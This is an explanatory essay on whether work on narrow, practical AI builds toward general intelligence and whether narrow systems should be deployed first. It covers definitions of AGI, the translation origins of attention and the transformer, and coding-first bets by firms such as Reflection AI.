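# Does Solving Practical Problems with AI Lead to General Intelligence? The Dispute, and the Case for Deploying Narrow Systems First

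## What narrow and general AI mean, and the two claims at issue

Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) build programs that do a particular useful job, such as reading a chest X-ray or forecasting a flood. A more ambitious goal is to build a machine with something like the breadth of human intelligence, usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The founders of the field in the 1950s aimed for that breadth. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) recounts how, after many attempts, most of their successors settled for programs that do particular jobs.

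Some people make the path claim, that solving practical problems with AI also builds toward general intelligence. Others make the narrow-first claim, that narrow systems should come into use before, or instead of, more general ones, whether or not they lead to general intelligence. Both claims depend on what "narrow" and "general" mean, and the meaning of "general" now also matters commercially. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and said that the model likely marks the onset of AGI.

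### Narrow systems, general models and the kind in between

A narrow system is an AI system built or trained for one task or field. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, does that job very well but cannot draft a letter. IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but moving it into insurance or call-centre work would have required engineers to reprogram much of it and people to score fresh data by hand. Adams and colleagues compared this to performing brain surgery on someone every time that person faces a new kind of task.

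A general model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, learns from broad data and can attempt many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each one. An adapted general model is one that has been trained further, instructed or given tools for a particular field. Claude Code, for instance, gives Anthropic's general model Claude a command line and file-editing tools for working on software.

Adapted general models cause a good deal of confusion because they look like applied AI but did not start out narrow. When a hospital gets good results from one, it has shown that general ability can serve a special purpose. The path claim requires the reverse, that work on special purposes leads to general ability.

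Generality is also separate from level of ability. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn from text how to continue it) were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president whom Musser interviewed, notes that although a language model also trains on a single task, predicting the next word, that task demands so much knowledge of the world that the trained model can attempt almost anything a user types. The range of things a finished system can attempt is therefore a better guide to its generality than the number of tasks it was trained on.

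### How these systems learn

A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. In training, a computer runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the right one, and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Fine-tuning continues this process on an existing model with a smaller set of examples. For instance, a developer might train a general model further on a few thousand radiology reports.

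In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from rewards instead of copying example answers. The model attempts a practice task, called an RL environment, which returns a reward, and training makes high-reward behaviour more likely. In programming, the environment can be a broken program with a set of automatic checks, and the reward can be one point if the repaired program passes them.

Transfer is a gain on one task that comes from training on another, much as knowing Spanish helps a person learn Italian. When training on one task makes a model worse at another, researchers call it negative transfer. Much of the path claim depends on transfer, because without it, solving many problems would produce only a collection of separate skills.

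### Three definitions of general intelligence

Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of the field, proposed the employment test in 2005. It measures progress toward human-level AI by the fraction of jobs, such as paralegal, dishwasher, computer programmer, roofer's helper, and marriage and family counsellor, that machines can do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces the passage, which takes these examples from an American job bank. According to *What is AGI?*, an explainer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Nilsson later relaxed the condition so that machines need only be capable of automating the jobs, since many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did.

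Under this test, the path claim is nearly true by arithmetic. If the list has a thousand jobs, a program that does a paralegal's work adds a thousandth to the score, however it works, and a thousand unrelated programs, one for each job, would score 100%. But in the same article, which Adams and colleagues quote, Nilsson argued against automating jobs with special-purpose systems and for "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach. MIRI favours the employment test but denies that a bundle of the best narrow programs, which it calls a "Kludge AI", would be a general intelligence, partly because the bundle might not transfer learning from one domain to another. A large enough bundle would still pass, because the test measures only how many of the jobs AI can do. Anyone who also cares how AI came to do them has to add a condition.

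OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The plural "systems" leaves open whether a single system must do all of this work. This definition also measures AI by practical work, but much useful AI falls short of it. A diagnostic program that needs a doctor's supervision is not highly autonomous, and one that is almost as good as a doctor does not outperform humans. Under this definition, the path claim becomes a factual question about whether products that assist people grow into systems that can replace them across most of the economy.

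OpenAI itself now uses the term AGI less strictly. At the Astra launch, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) quotes a report that Brockman, when asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The evidence did not match the charter either. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%...* (2026) noted that OpenAI highlighted a score on a puzzle benchmark but gave no result for GDPval, its own test of paid work.

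That benchmark belongs to a rival definition. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Skill alone is poor evidence, because a developer can buy it, either by building in knowledge of the task (priors) or by supplying endless practice (experience). The definition therefore sets skill against what it cost. In rough form:

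intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how much a test requires beyond what practice already covered. Chollet distinguishes the learner from what it produces, which the paper calls a skill program. A training procedure that can learn many games could count as intelligent, but the chess program it produces is only a fixed result.

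In an extreme case, a lookup table could store situations from a video game, each with a good move, and answer a new situation with the move for the nearest stored one. With enough data, it would play superbly but learn almost nothing that would help with a different game. On this view, a narrow success is no evidence of progress toward generality, however useful the system. Chollet writes that "there is no clear path from the specific to the general" because a machine can find a way to play chess well without the planning and reasoning a person needs.

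Chollet's example was OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players in a version of the game with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release. OpenAI had called it a step toward systems that could handle the complexity of the real world, an inference that critics call the first-step fallacy.

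The three definitions are easier to compare with a little notation. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define the generality of a model M as its expected performance across a range of tasks:

E(M) = average of f(M, t) over tasks t drawn from Q

f(M, t) is the model's performance on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q sets how much each task counts. The resulting number is meant to measure only breadth and reliability, not a hidden trait called intelligence. If Q gives Nilsson's jobs equal weight and each is scored 0 or 1, the formula gives the employment test. If tasks are instead weighted by economic value, only those on which the system, unaided, beats people are counted, and the system must pass more than half, the result is close to the charter's definition. Neither version accounts for how the system acquired its skills, but Chollet's denominator does. A record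 of practical successes can therefore look like steady progress under the employment test and the charter, but like very little under Chollet's definition.

This does not make efficiency the correct definition, and Chollet does not say it is the only valid one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, identifies a practical weakness: Chollet's benchmark may measure aptitude at one class of puzzle. The benchmark series, ARC-AGI, sets unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge, and its third version consists of small games with no instructions. The 2026 results lend some support to this concern. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when the software around the model let it carry forward only notes it chose, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its reasoning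 between requests. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

That is a strong result for a general model on efficiency of action, achieved on the sceptic's own test. It is weaker evidence on how much data went into the model beforehand, which also counts under the definition. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model with only 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers), trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of the older ARC-AGI-2. The previous year's winning entry had scored 24.03% on the private leaderboard. Evidently, a small specialised model can make some progress on a test of generality. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of claims about language models, called Astra's success impressive but not proof of AGI, and expected it to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

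### Why the two claims are independent

The path claim is a prediction about cause and effect. It has a modest version, in which applied work contributes something to general intelligence, and a bold one, in which applied work is enough to produce it. The narrow-first claim is a recommendation that depends on benefits, costs and dangers. A health ministry can have good reason to want a program that screens for tuberculosis even if the program contributes nothing to general intelligence. Chollet doubts that such programs lead to generality but doesn't object to them, since he thinks skill at a task is the right thing to measure when that task is all one wants done. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, argues that new technology often transforms a process instead of copying what people did in it, so a machine's human-level abilities may be no guide to how useful it will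 be.

People can therefore accept both claims, only one, or neither. An investor may back medical AI as the surest way to reach AGI and accept both. Someone who fears AGI may want protein predictors and flood models because they will never become AGI. A company may sell coding tools to pay for a more general model, and so accept the path claim without preferring narrow systems. In 2005, Nilsson came close to rejecting both claims, at least as a research plan, by proposing to build the educable machine directly. Others reject the terms of the question because they think "general" is a confused goal.

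The investor and the person who fears AGI would both support more narrow AI, but their reasons cannot both be right. If applied work does build toward general intelligence, the cautious supporter is helping to create what narrow systems were meant to avoid. If it does not, the investor has funded a useful medical product but no progress toward general intelligence. Evidence of strong transfer from medical imaging to other fields would please the investor and alarm the cautious supporter. The cautious supporter could reply that a slow path may still be safer than a fast one, but that is a weaker position than believing there is no path.

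### Five ways applied work could lead to generality

"Builds toward" can describe several quite different mechanisms, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

1. Reusable methods. Researchers invent a technique for one practical problem and it turns out to work on many, as happened with the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced for machine translation in 2017 and that now underlies most language models.
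2. The demands of a hard field. Some fields may be so demanding that a machine could master them only by acquiring broad abilities. Software engineering is the favourite candidate, because a programmer must interpret vague requests, plan, and find mistakes.
3. Skills that carry over in training. A model that practises one kind of task may improve at others through transfer: practice at repairing programs, for example, might also teach it to check its steps in a legal argument.
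4. Money and data from users. Customers pay for the computing power behind the next model, and their behaviour shows developers what to fix. Alfred Spector, then head of research at Google, had the data half of this in mind when he proposed a "combination hypothesis", which MIRI quotes: join several narrow technologies, keep people in the loop giving feedback, and the whole becomes intelligent.
5. AI tools that speed up AI research. A tool that somebody built for ordinary programming can also write the code for AI experiments. OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* predicts that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within the next few years.

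Money and research tools could bring general intelligence closer even if no skill transferred from one field to another. A profitable narrow product would be enough to provide the money. The hard-field argument depends on a much stronger assumption, that no shortcut exists, and engineers are good at finding shortcuts. MIRI gives the example of Google's self-driving car. A researcher in the 1960s might well have taken such a car as a sign that AGI had arrived, but Google got it to work partly by first mapping, in great detail, almost every road it would drive on.

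## The view that practical problems produce general methods

The best historical support for the path claim is that work on practical problems has produced reusable methods. *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning* (Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues, 2024) makes this case most fully. Its eleven authors work in areas such as climate, health and ecology. They argue that work on real problems has advanced machine learning as a whole, and that the field undervalues such work in reviewing papers, hiring and teaching. They don't discuss general intelligence, so their argument can support only the modest version of the path claim, in which applied work contributes something.

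### How application-driven research differs from benchmark-driven research

Most machine learning research starts with an idea for a better algorithm, which the researcher tests on a benchmark, a standard dataset with a standard score, such as the photograph collection ImageNet. Rolnick and colleagues call this methods-driven research, and note that three popular benchmarks drew 26,000 citations in 2023. Application-driven research starts with a practical problem, which changes the tasks, the metrics, the use of expert knowledge and the design of the method.

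A benchmark comes with a defined task, but in an application, working out the task can be a large part of the job. Before a ministry can apply machine learning to food shortages, for example, someone has to decide what to predict, from which data and how far ahead.

The right metrics also vary more than benchmark scores suggest. Labelling land cover in satellite images and identifying animals in photographs are both image classification, and a methods-driven researcher would probably score both by accuracy. But a land-cover program has to process huge areas, often on modest computers, so the amount of computation it needs matters too. Ecologists who count animals need to know how uncertain each identification is, because the counts go into further models. Researchers normally test on a random share of the examples held back from training, but this can greatly overstate how well a crop map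 will work in a new region if the test fields lie next to the training fields. Application-driven researchers therefore hold back whole regions or periods.

Real problems often come with few labelled examples, so researchers compensate with expert knowledge. For instance, satellites record more than red, green and blue light, but a model trained on ordinary photographs can't take the extra channels as input. Application-driven researchers build models that use these channels and the location of each image.

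Application-driven researchers build the structure of the problem into the method. If mass must be conserved, for example, they can add a network layer that enforces conservation or a training penalty for violating it. Methods-driven researchers prefer designs that assume as little as possible about the problem, so that one algorithm can work on many problems.

Rolnick and colleagues point out that on many satellite-imaging problems a random forest, an older technique that combines many simple decision trees, works better than the much-admired Vision Transformer. This is good evidence that benchmark success does not guarantee usefulness, but the claim that methods from applied work will spread needs another premise.

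### Why a method might spread

Their premise is that "real-world challenges may share more underlying structure with each other" than with benchmarks, which are often artificial. This is plausible because rivers, crops and hospital patients all produce data with gaps, rare events and conditions that drift over time, all of which a tidy benchmark may lack. Climate change is a clear example of drift, because a model trained on past weather has to work in a different future climate.

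The main example given for this view is the Fourier neural operator, which researchers developed to solve the equations of fluid flow. Conventional solvers are slow because they work through such equations step by step on a fine grid. The neural operator learns from solved examples to predict a problem's solution directly from its conditions, and does part of its computation on waves of different lengths instead of on grid points. Other researchers have since used it to add detail to coarse climate data and to predict how stress spreads through composite materials.

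In each of these seemingly unrelated fields, some quantity varies across space, and what happens at one point depends on what happens elsewhere. The method spread to the wide class of problems with this structure. It is still some way from general, though, because it would not help in drafting a contract.

The iNaturalist dataset grew out of research on identifying species from photographs, where a few common species have many pictures and many rare ones have hardly any. Researchers now use it widely to test how well a system learns from rare classes, a difficulty that also arises with uncommon diseases and unusual machine faults. In this case the application produced a benchmark rather than an algorithm, which fits the authors' view that the two kinds of research should contribute to each other.

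### How translation led to attention and the transformer

The strongest example, the transformer, lies outside their paper. Attention, the idea at its centre, also came from work on machine translation.

In 2014 a typical neural translation system had two parts. An encoder went through the English sentence word by word and compressed it into a list of numbers, and a decoder produced the French from that list. The list was the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty. *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (2014) reported that such systems did fairly well on short sentences and much worse on long ones, probably because the list was too small to hold a long sentence.

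Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) give an example of the damage in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. The system had to translate an English sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients to a hospital because of his status as a health care worker. It translated the beginning correctly, but ended the French with "en fonction de son état de santé", or "depending on his state of health".

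Their remedy was to keep a separate list of numbers for every English word, and to let the decoder combine these lists afresh each time it produced a French word. If h₁ to hₙ are the lists for the n English words, the decoder's information for French word i is a weighted sum:

cᵢ = αᵢ₁h₁ + αᵢ₂h₂ + … + αᵢₙhₙ

A small network scores how well each English word matches the next French word to be produced, and a formula turns the scores into the weights α, which are positive and add up to 1. Researchers call this mechanism attention. Training adjusts the scoring network together with the rest of the system, so nobody has to mark which English word goes with which French one. When the system translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it gave most weight to "Area" first and then moved back one word at a time.

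Bahdanau and colleagues trained systems with and without attention on the same 348 million words. Attention raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations out of 100, from 17.82 to 26.75, and the score no longer fell on sentences of 50 words or more. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) reports a gain of 5.0 BLEU points from attention in translation between English and German.

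These systems still had a second bottleneck. They were recurrent, meaning that the computation for each word needed the result for the word before it. Graphics chips are fast because they do many calculations at once, and recurrence prevented them from working on a whole sentence together. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and relied on attention alone, applying it among the words of a single sentence as well as between the two languages. They named the design the transformer. Its central formula is:

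Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each word has three lists of numbers: a query (a row of Q), a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V). QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of query and key. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing too large, and softmax turns them into weights that add up to 1. The output for each word is a weighted average of the values. During training the computer can do this for all the words at once, and any two words are one step apart however much text lies between them.

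Vaswani and colleagues tested the design on two standard translation tasks. It scored 28.4 on English to German, more than 2 points above the best earlier system, and used less than a third of that system's training computation. It scored 41.8 on English to French after three and a half days of training on eight chips. They also tested it on marking the grammatical structure of English sentences. With about 40,000 training sentences and very little tuning, the transformer scored 91.3, against 91.7 for the best specialised parser that learned from the same sentences. This was an early sign that the design would work beyond translation, and they planned to try it on images, audio and video.

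Translation research also contributed byte-pair encoding, which general models still use. The 2014 system had a vocabulary of only 30,000 words in each language and replaced every other word with a marker for "unknown". It scored 26.75 on all test sentences and 34.16 on those without unknown words, so the limited vocabulary hurt its translations. Translation researchers later adopted byte-pair encoding, which splits rare words into common fragments so that a limited vocabulary can cover almost any text. Vaswani and colleagues used it for German, and OpenAI used it in its first GPT model.

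### Applications supplied components, but not generality

The transformer of 2017 was still a narrow system. A copy trained to translate English into German could do only that. Researchers then changed what it learned from. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained the decoder half of the design to predict the next word of any text, while Google trained the encoder half to fill in missing words, producing a model called BERT.

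In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018), Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model on more than 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it for 12 language tasks and set new records on 9 of them. The model's decoder-only design also came from practical work, a project that generated Wikipedia articles by summarising other documents.

They also removed parts of the system to measure how much each contributed. The full system averaged 74.7 on eight tasks. Replacing the transformer, a design that came from translation, with an LSTM, the usual recurrent network of the time, lowered the average by 5.6 points to 69.1. Keeping the transformer but removing the broad text provided by the books lowered it by 14.8 points to 59.9.

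Later language models trained on far more text than translation could have supplied. A translation system learns from sentences that exist in both languages, and Vaswani and colleagues had 4.5 million such pairs for German and 36 million for French. A model that predicts the next word can learn from any text. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) describes how GPT-2 learned some tasks from web text without fine-tuning, and how GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt. GPT-3 still scored well below fine-tuned systems on a standard set of language tests.

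The history of attention, the transformer and byte-pair encoding strongly supports the claim that parts of today's general models began as solutions to practical problems. It gives little support to the claim that work on practical problems made the models broad, because their breadth came from varied text and from scale.

The components still matter a lot, and more so as models grow. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and LSTMs and measured how much computation each needed to reach the same performance. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much at a modest level of performance and 29 times as much at a higher level. Extending the trend to 2023 training budgets gives a factor of 352. Because efficiency gains multiply, the researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the switch from LSTM to transformer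 accounts for 72% of the progress they could measure between 2012 and 2023.

The factor of 352 is extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and small errors in the trend would change it substantially. If it is roughly right, translation research produced the most valuable single component of modern language models. But most of that value appeared only when companies trained models with hundreds of times more computation than the 2017 translation experiments used.

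Since then, better data seems to have contributed more than better designs, at least in small experiments. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reported experiments that combined public model designs and public text collections from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the computation needed for a given result 12-fold, and better models cut it 3.7-fold. The comparison starts with GPT-2, so it leaves out the gain from the transformer itself. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* adds that later design changes may have mattered mainly because they kept very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that small experiments would miss. The better data came mostly from larger and better-filtered collections of web pages rather than from farms or clinics, and this is relevant to the path claim.

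Defenders of applied research can fairly reply that Radford and colleagues turned to unlabelled text because of a practical constraint, the same scarcity of labelled examples that Rolnick and colleagues emphasise. But application-driven researchers make up for this scarcity with knowledge of the particular problem, whereas Radford and colleagues used text on any subject. Their approach led to general models.

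### The methods that never spread

Even the claim about components rests on examples that people picked after the fact. Fourier neural operators and attention are famous because they spread. If an irrigation program's clever training method was never used again, people are unlikely to write about it.

Judging whether practical problems are an especially good source of methods requires comparing the share of application-driven methods that spread with the same share for methods-driven research. Suppose that 10,000 applied projects yielded ten widely used methods and that 2,000 benchmark projects also yielded ten. The list of applied successes would be just as long and impressive, but a benchmark project would have been five times as likely to produce a widely used method.

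The available counts do not settle this question, because they do not sort methods by whether they came from practical problems. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and sorts them by technical type. Of six innovations it presents as examples, the transformer and byte-pair encoding came from work on translation. The other four reduce the resources neural networks need or make them easier to train, whatever the task. Two in six is a sizable share, but the six are illustrations rather than a representative sample, and a catalogue of methods used in successful models leaves out everything that failed.

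Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, grouped innovations by company and found that, among the ten largest documented language models of the time, developers had adopted Google's most often and OpenAI's about a third as often. *AI Marker-based Large-scale AI Literature Mining* (2020) tracks methods across 122,446 papers by year and country. A proper test of Rolnick and colleagues' argument would take a similar effort that also recorded the original purpose of each method.

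Anyone making such a count would also have to decide how to classify the transformer. Translation is a practical problem, but the 2017 paper looks like methods-driven research by the four contrasts above. Vaswani and colleagues used a standard dataset and a standard score, trained on millions of sentence pairs, and built in no knowledge of grammar. Bahdanau and colleagues' work is closer to application-driven research because it began with a specific failure on long sentences, but it too used the standard data and score. The transformer is therefore weak evidence for the application-driven research that Rolnick and colleagues recommend, even though it is the best example of a practical problem producing a general method.

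Practical need also produced training data. The translation data of 2014 included 421 million words from the United Nations and 61 million from the European Parliament. Those texts exist in several languages because the institutions have to publish them that way. Without that need, researchers would have had far less data with which to discover that attention worked.

The missing failures do not justify the opposite conclusion either. Rich Heimann, then head of AI at a cybersecurity company, argued in TechTalks' *All roads lead to AGI, or do they?* that solving a problem teaches people about that problem but nothing fundamental about intelligence. This may be true of most applied projects, but not of attention, which began as a way to handle long sentences and turned out to work on almost any kind of sequence.

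Applied work can also be a good source of components even if few projects produce one. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the other innovations they measured improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5. When one invention outweighs nearly all the rest, it could justify a field's work even after a great many failures. But a single case is little help in predicting when another will come, or from which field. A funder should therefore back a flood-forecasting project for its forecasts, and treat any general method as a bonus.

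Some supporters of application-driven research do not rely on general methods. Hartman, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, build on Rolnick and colleagues but emphasize responsibility. They propose that researchers first form a team that includes the people a system will affect, then choose methods, ethical commitments and measures of success that suit the setting, and finally test the system in stages. They want researchers to ask at the outset whether AI is the right tool.

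Hartman and colleagues also take up the objection that general intelligence would meet all these needs anyway. They concede that their approach "is not generalisable in the way AGI and its precursors aspire to be", but answer that very large models are hard to understand and that a defect in one passes into every product built on it. They also criticise "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, which argues that methods relying on massive computation have historically beaten those relying on human knowledge. They object that this way of thinking pushes social and ethical context aside. That is a reason to want a different kind of AI, but it does not show that Sutton has the history wrong. The transformer had no grammar built in and became general through data and computation, much as one would expect from Sutton's account.

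## The view that one hard practical field, such as coding, leads to the rest

Translation research contributed a component to general models, but some people expect much more from a single practical field, usually programming. They think a machine that mastered it would already have most of what general intelligence requires.

### Reflection AI's bet on coding

The start-up Reflection AI stated this view more directly than most. Its founders, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, came from Google DeepMind, where Antonoglou helped create AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Reflection AI's *A Path to Superintelligence* (2025) proposes building a superintelligent system that writes software on its own, then using it as the blueprint for every other kind of work done on a computer. The company expected the necessary breakthroughs, such as advanced reasoning and iterative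 self-improvement, to "extend naturally to broader categories of computer work".

*Partnering with Reflection*, an announcement by Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors, quotes Laskin as saying, "We're working on the root node problem of our lifetime." In a tree diagram, the root node is the point from which all the branches grow. Laskin seems to mean superintelligence as a whole, with coding as the way to reach it.

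Reflection's statement asserts that coding ability will extend to other work but gives few reasons. The usual argument has three steps:

1. Code is how software acts on the world. Programs move money, book flights and run factory machines, so a model that can write and run code can do these things as well as describe them.
2. A computer can check the results. Chowdhery (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Coding*, a talk by a Reflection researcher, calls this execution feedback: run the program and see whether it works. Reinforcement learning needs a great many such judgements, and they are much cheaper to get for a program than for a business plan.
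3. Code can reach most other computer work. A model asked to reconcile two sets of accounts can write a short script that compares them. Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer, a publication about AI, in January 2026 that Claude Code was really a general-purpose agent and already a pretty good knowledge worker.

The third step is easier for Reflection than for most people who talk about general intelligence, because the company defines superintelligence as an autonomous system that will do most cognitive work on a computer. That definition covers most of a paralegal's job, but not the jobs of dishwasher and roofer's helper on Nilsson's list. Reflection could therefore fully achieve its goal with a machine that is still well short of passing the employment test.

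### Problems that seemed to need full intelligence

The idea behind the bet is much older than Reflection. Since the 1980s, researchers have used the term "AI-complete" for a problem so hard that solving it would take the full range of human intelligence. They modelled the term on "NP-complete", from the theory of computation. A computer can quickly translate every problem in a large class, called NP, into a case of any NP-complete problem, so a fast method for solving one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

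Nobody has a comparable proof for any AI-complete problem. Researchers called language understanding and translation AI-complete because they could not see how a machine would do them without broad knowledge of the world. The 2017 transformer then set records in translation, though it could do little else. It still fell short of a good human translator.

The comparison with NP-completeness also helps show where the argument about coding is weak. Coding would play the role of an NP-complete problem only if any other computer task could easily be translated into a programming task. Reconciling accounts can be translated this way. But if a client wants to know whether to settle a lawsuit, asking for a program that prints good advice doesn't make the question any easier, because the programmer must still work out what good advice would be.

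Chess was once a leading candidate for such a problem. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be a general intelligence.

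In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a computer that could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. It looked ahead through possible moves and replies, scored the resulting positions using rules its engineers tuned with help from grandmasters, and chose the move that led to the best score against the opponent's best replies. Special-purpose chips let it examine about 200 million positions a second.

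Speed alone would not have been enough. A chess position has roughly 35 legal moves, so looking 12 half-moves ahead means considering about 35¹², or 3.4 billion billion, positions. At Deep Blue's speed this would take more than 500 years. But once a program has found a reply that refutes a move, it can skip the other replies to that move. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, cuts the number of positions to about 2 × 35⁶, or 3.7 billion, if the program always tries the best moves first. Deep Blue could search that many in less than 20 seconds. Real programs do not order moves perfectly, but they come close enough for the shortcut to save an enormous amount of time.

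Newell, Shaw and Simon had a reasonable basis for their expectation, since people who play chess well use planning, memory and judgement. But they wrongly assumed that a machine would need the same abilities. Chollet's objection to inferring general intelligence from skill at a task rests largely on this history.

### How far coding resembles chess

Programming looks like a much better candidate than chess. Chess has short rules and a clear result, while a programmer often starts with a vague request from someone who has not decided what they want. Sequoia Capital notes that most engineers spend most of their time on work other than writing new code, including fixing bugs, reviewing colleagues' work, planning and updating documents.

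SiliconANGLE's *Reflection AI’s autonomous coding agent Asimov learns from more than just code* (2025) describes Reflection's first product, which read a company's emails, chat messages and project notes along with its code to answer engineers' questions about why the software worked as it did. Antonoglou said that much of what a large engineering team knows is not written down in its code. If he is right, mastering software engineering means understanding a good deal about organisations and people, as the argument requires.

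The argument that coding leads to general intelligence relies partly on computers being able to check results. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but it can't easily check whether the program was worth writing or whether the client will be happy with it. The checkable part of programming is the part most like chess, and it is also the part on which reinforcement learning works best. A developer could therefore train a model to pass tests at a superhuman level without the model acquiring the judgement that made programming seem so demanding. In a talk, Chowdhery identifies the related difficulty of turning occasional correct answers into reliable behaviour across a whole engineering workflow.

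Recent progress fits this worry. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, found that the growth of AI capabilities had sped up on three metrics, with the speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted those fields, and software can check answers in them automatically. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks with answers that are harder to check. It found no acceleration on another test, in which models worked without external tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison and could easily have missed a speed-up.

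Unlike Deep Blue, which could only play chess, the strongest coding systems of 2026 are general models that developers have adapted to programming. Nobody has built a system that can write large pieces of software but cannot discuss a novel. This suggests that programming draws on broad abilities, but it does not show that coding produces those abilities, as the bet requires.

Reflection's own plan doesn't test that either, because it starts with large language models and then uses reinforcement learning to make them more autonomous. In describing its team's earlier work, the company calls AlphaGo and its successors, built between 2013 and 2020, "narrow superintelligent systems", and calls language models such as PaLM and ChatGPT, from 2020 to 2024, generally intelligent. The language models came from training on broad text, not from the Go programs. Even if Reflection had built a superb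 programmer and extended it to all office work, much of the breadth would have been there from the start. How much coding practice adds to that breadth has to be tested by experiments on transfer, which a later section covers.

### What the firms that made such bets built next

Asimov, released in July 2025, was a modest start on the plan because it mainly answered questions about software. In a survey by the company, reported by SiliconANGLE, developers of large open-source projects liked Asimov's responses to 82% of their prompts, compared with 63% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found the idea promising but unproven, and worried about a system that reads private messages.

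Reflection then broadened its aims. Lightspeed's *Open Intelligence for Everyone* (2025), which another of its investors updated in August 2026, describes the company's main product as a family of open-weight models, which customers can download, run on their own machines and modify. The models cover reasoning, coding and multi-step agent tasks. The company earns money by adapting and installing them for businesses and governments, and by licensing them to developers. It still works on autonomous coding.

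Lightspeed presents the new models as building on Reflection's work in software engineering, and some of the training methods probably did carry over. But Reflection had planned to build a superintelligent coder first and expand afterwards, and it began training general models without having announced such a coder. Competition from the larger laboratories' coding products may have influenced that decision as much as any discovery about intelligence did.

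Jason Warner, a former chief technology officer of GitHub, and Eiso Kant founded poolside in 2023 on a similar premise. They expected software development to be among the first fields in which AI would reach human ability, and saw it as a route to general intelligence. The company trained its models partly by running the code they wrote and rewarding them when it worked. Its early products were Malibu, a model for programming tasks, and Point, which completes code as a developer types. In October 2025 poolside announced plans for a two-gigawatt campus in West Texas, which would provide far more computing power than a code-completion product would need.

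Covariant bet on robotics. From 2017 it developed software for robot arms that pick goods out of warehouse bins, a job that constantly requires them to handle unfamiliar objects. In March 2024 it introduced RFM-1, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on text, images, video, robot actions and sensor readings. Later that year Amazon hired Covariant's leading founders and licensed its models.

All three firms became more ambitious, but none followed the sequence that Reflection proposed, which was to master one field first and then carry the finished system into others. Reflection and Covariant broadened their systems by training on more varied material, as language model developers had done before them. Three companies are too few to refute the general idea, and a firm can change its plans for reasons that have little to do with whether they would have worked.

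### Coding as a way to speed up AI research

Coding offers a possible route to general intelligence that chess and warehouse work don't. AI researchers write a lot of software, so a model that programs well can help build the next model, whether or not its skill transfers to law or medicine.

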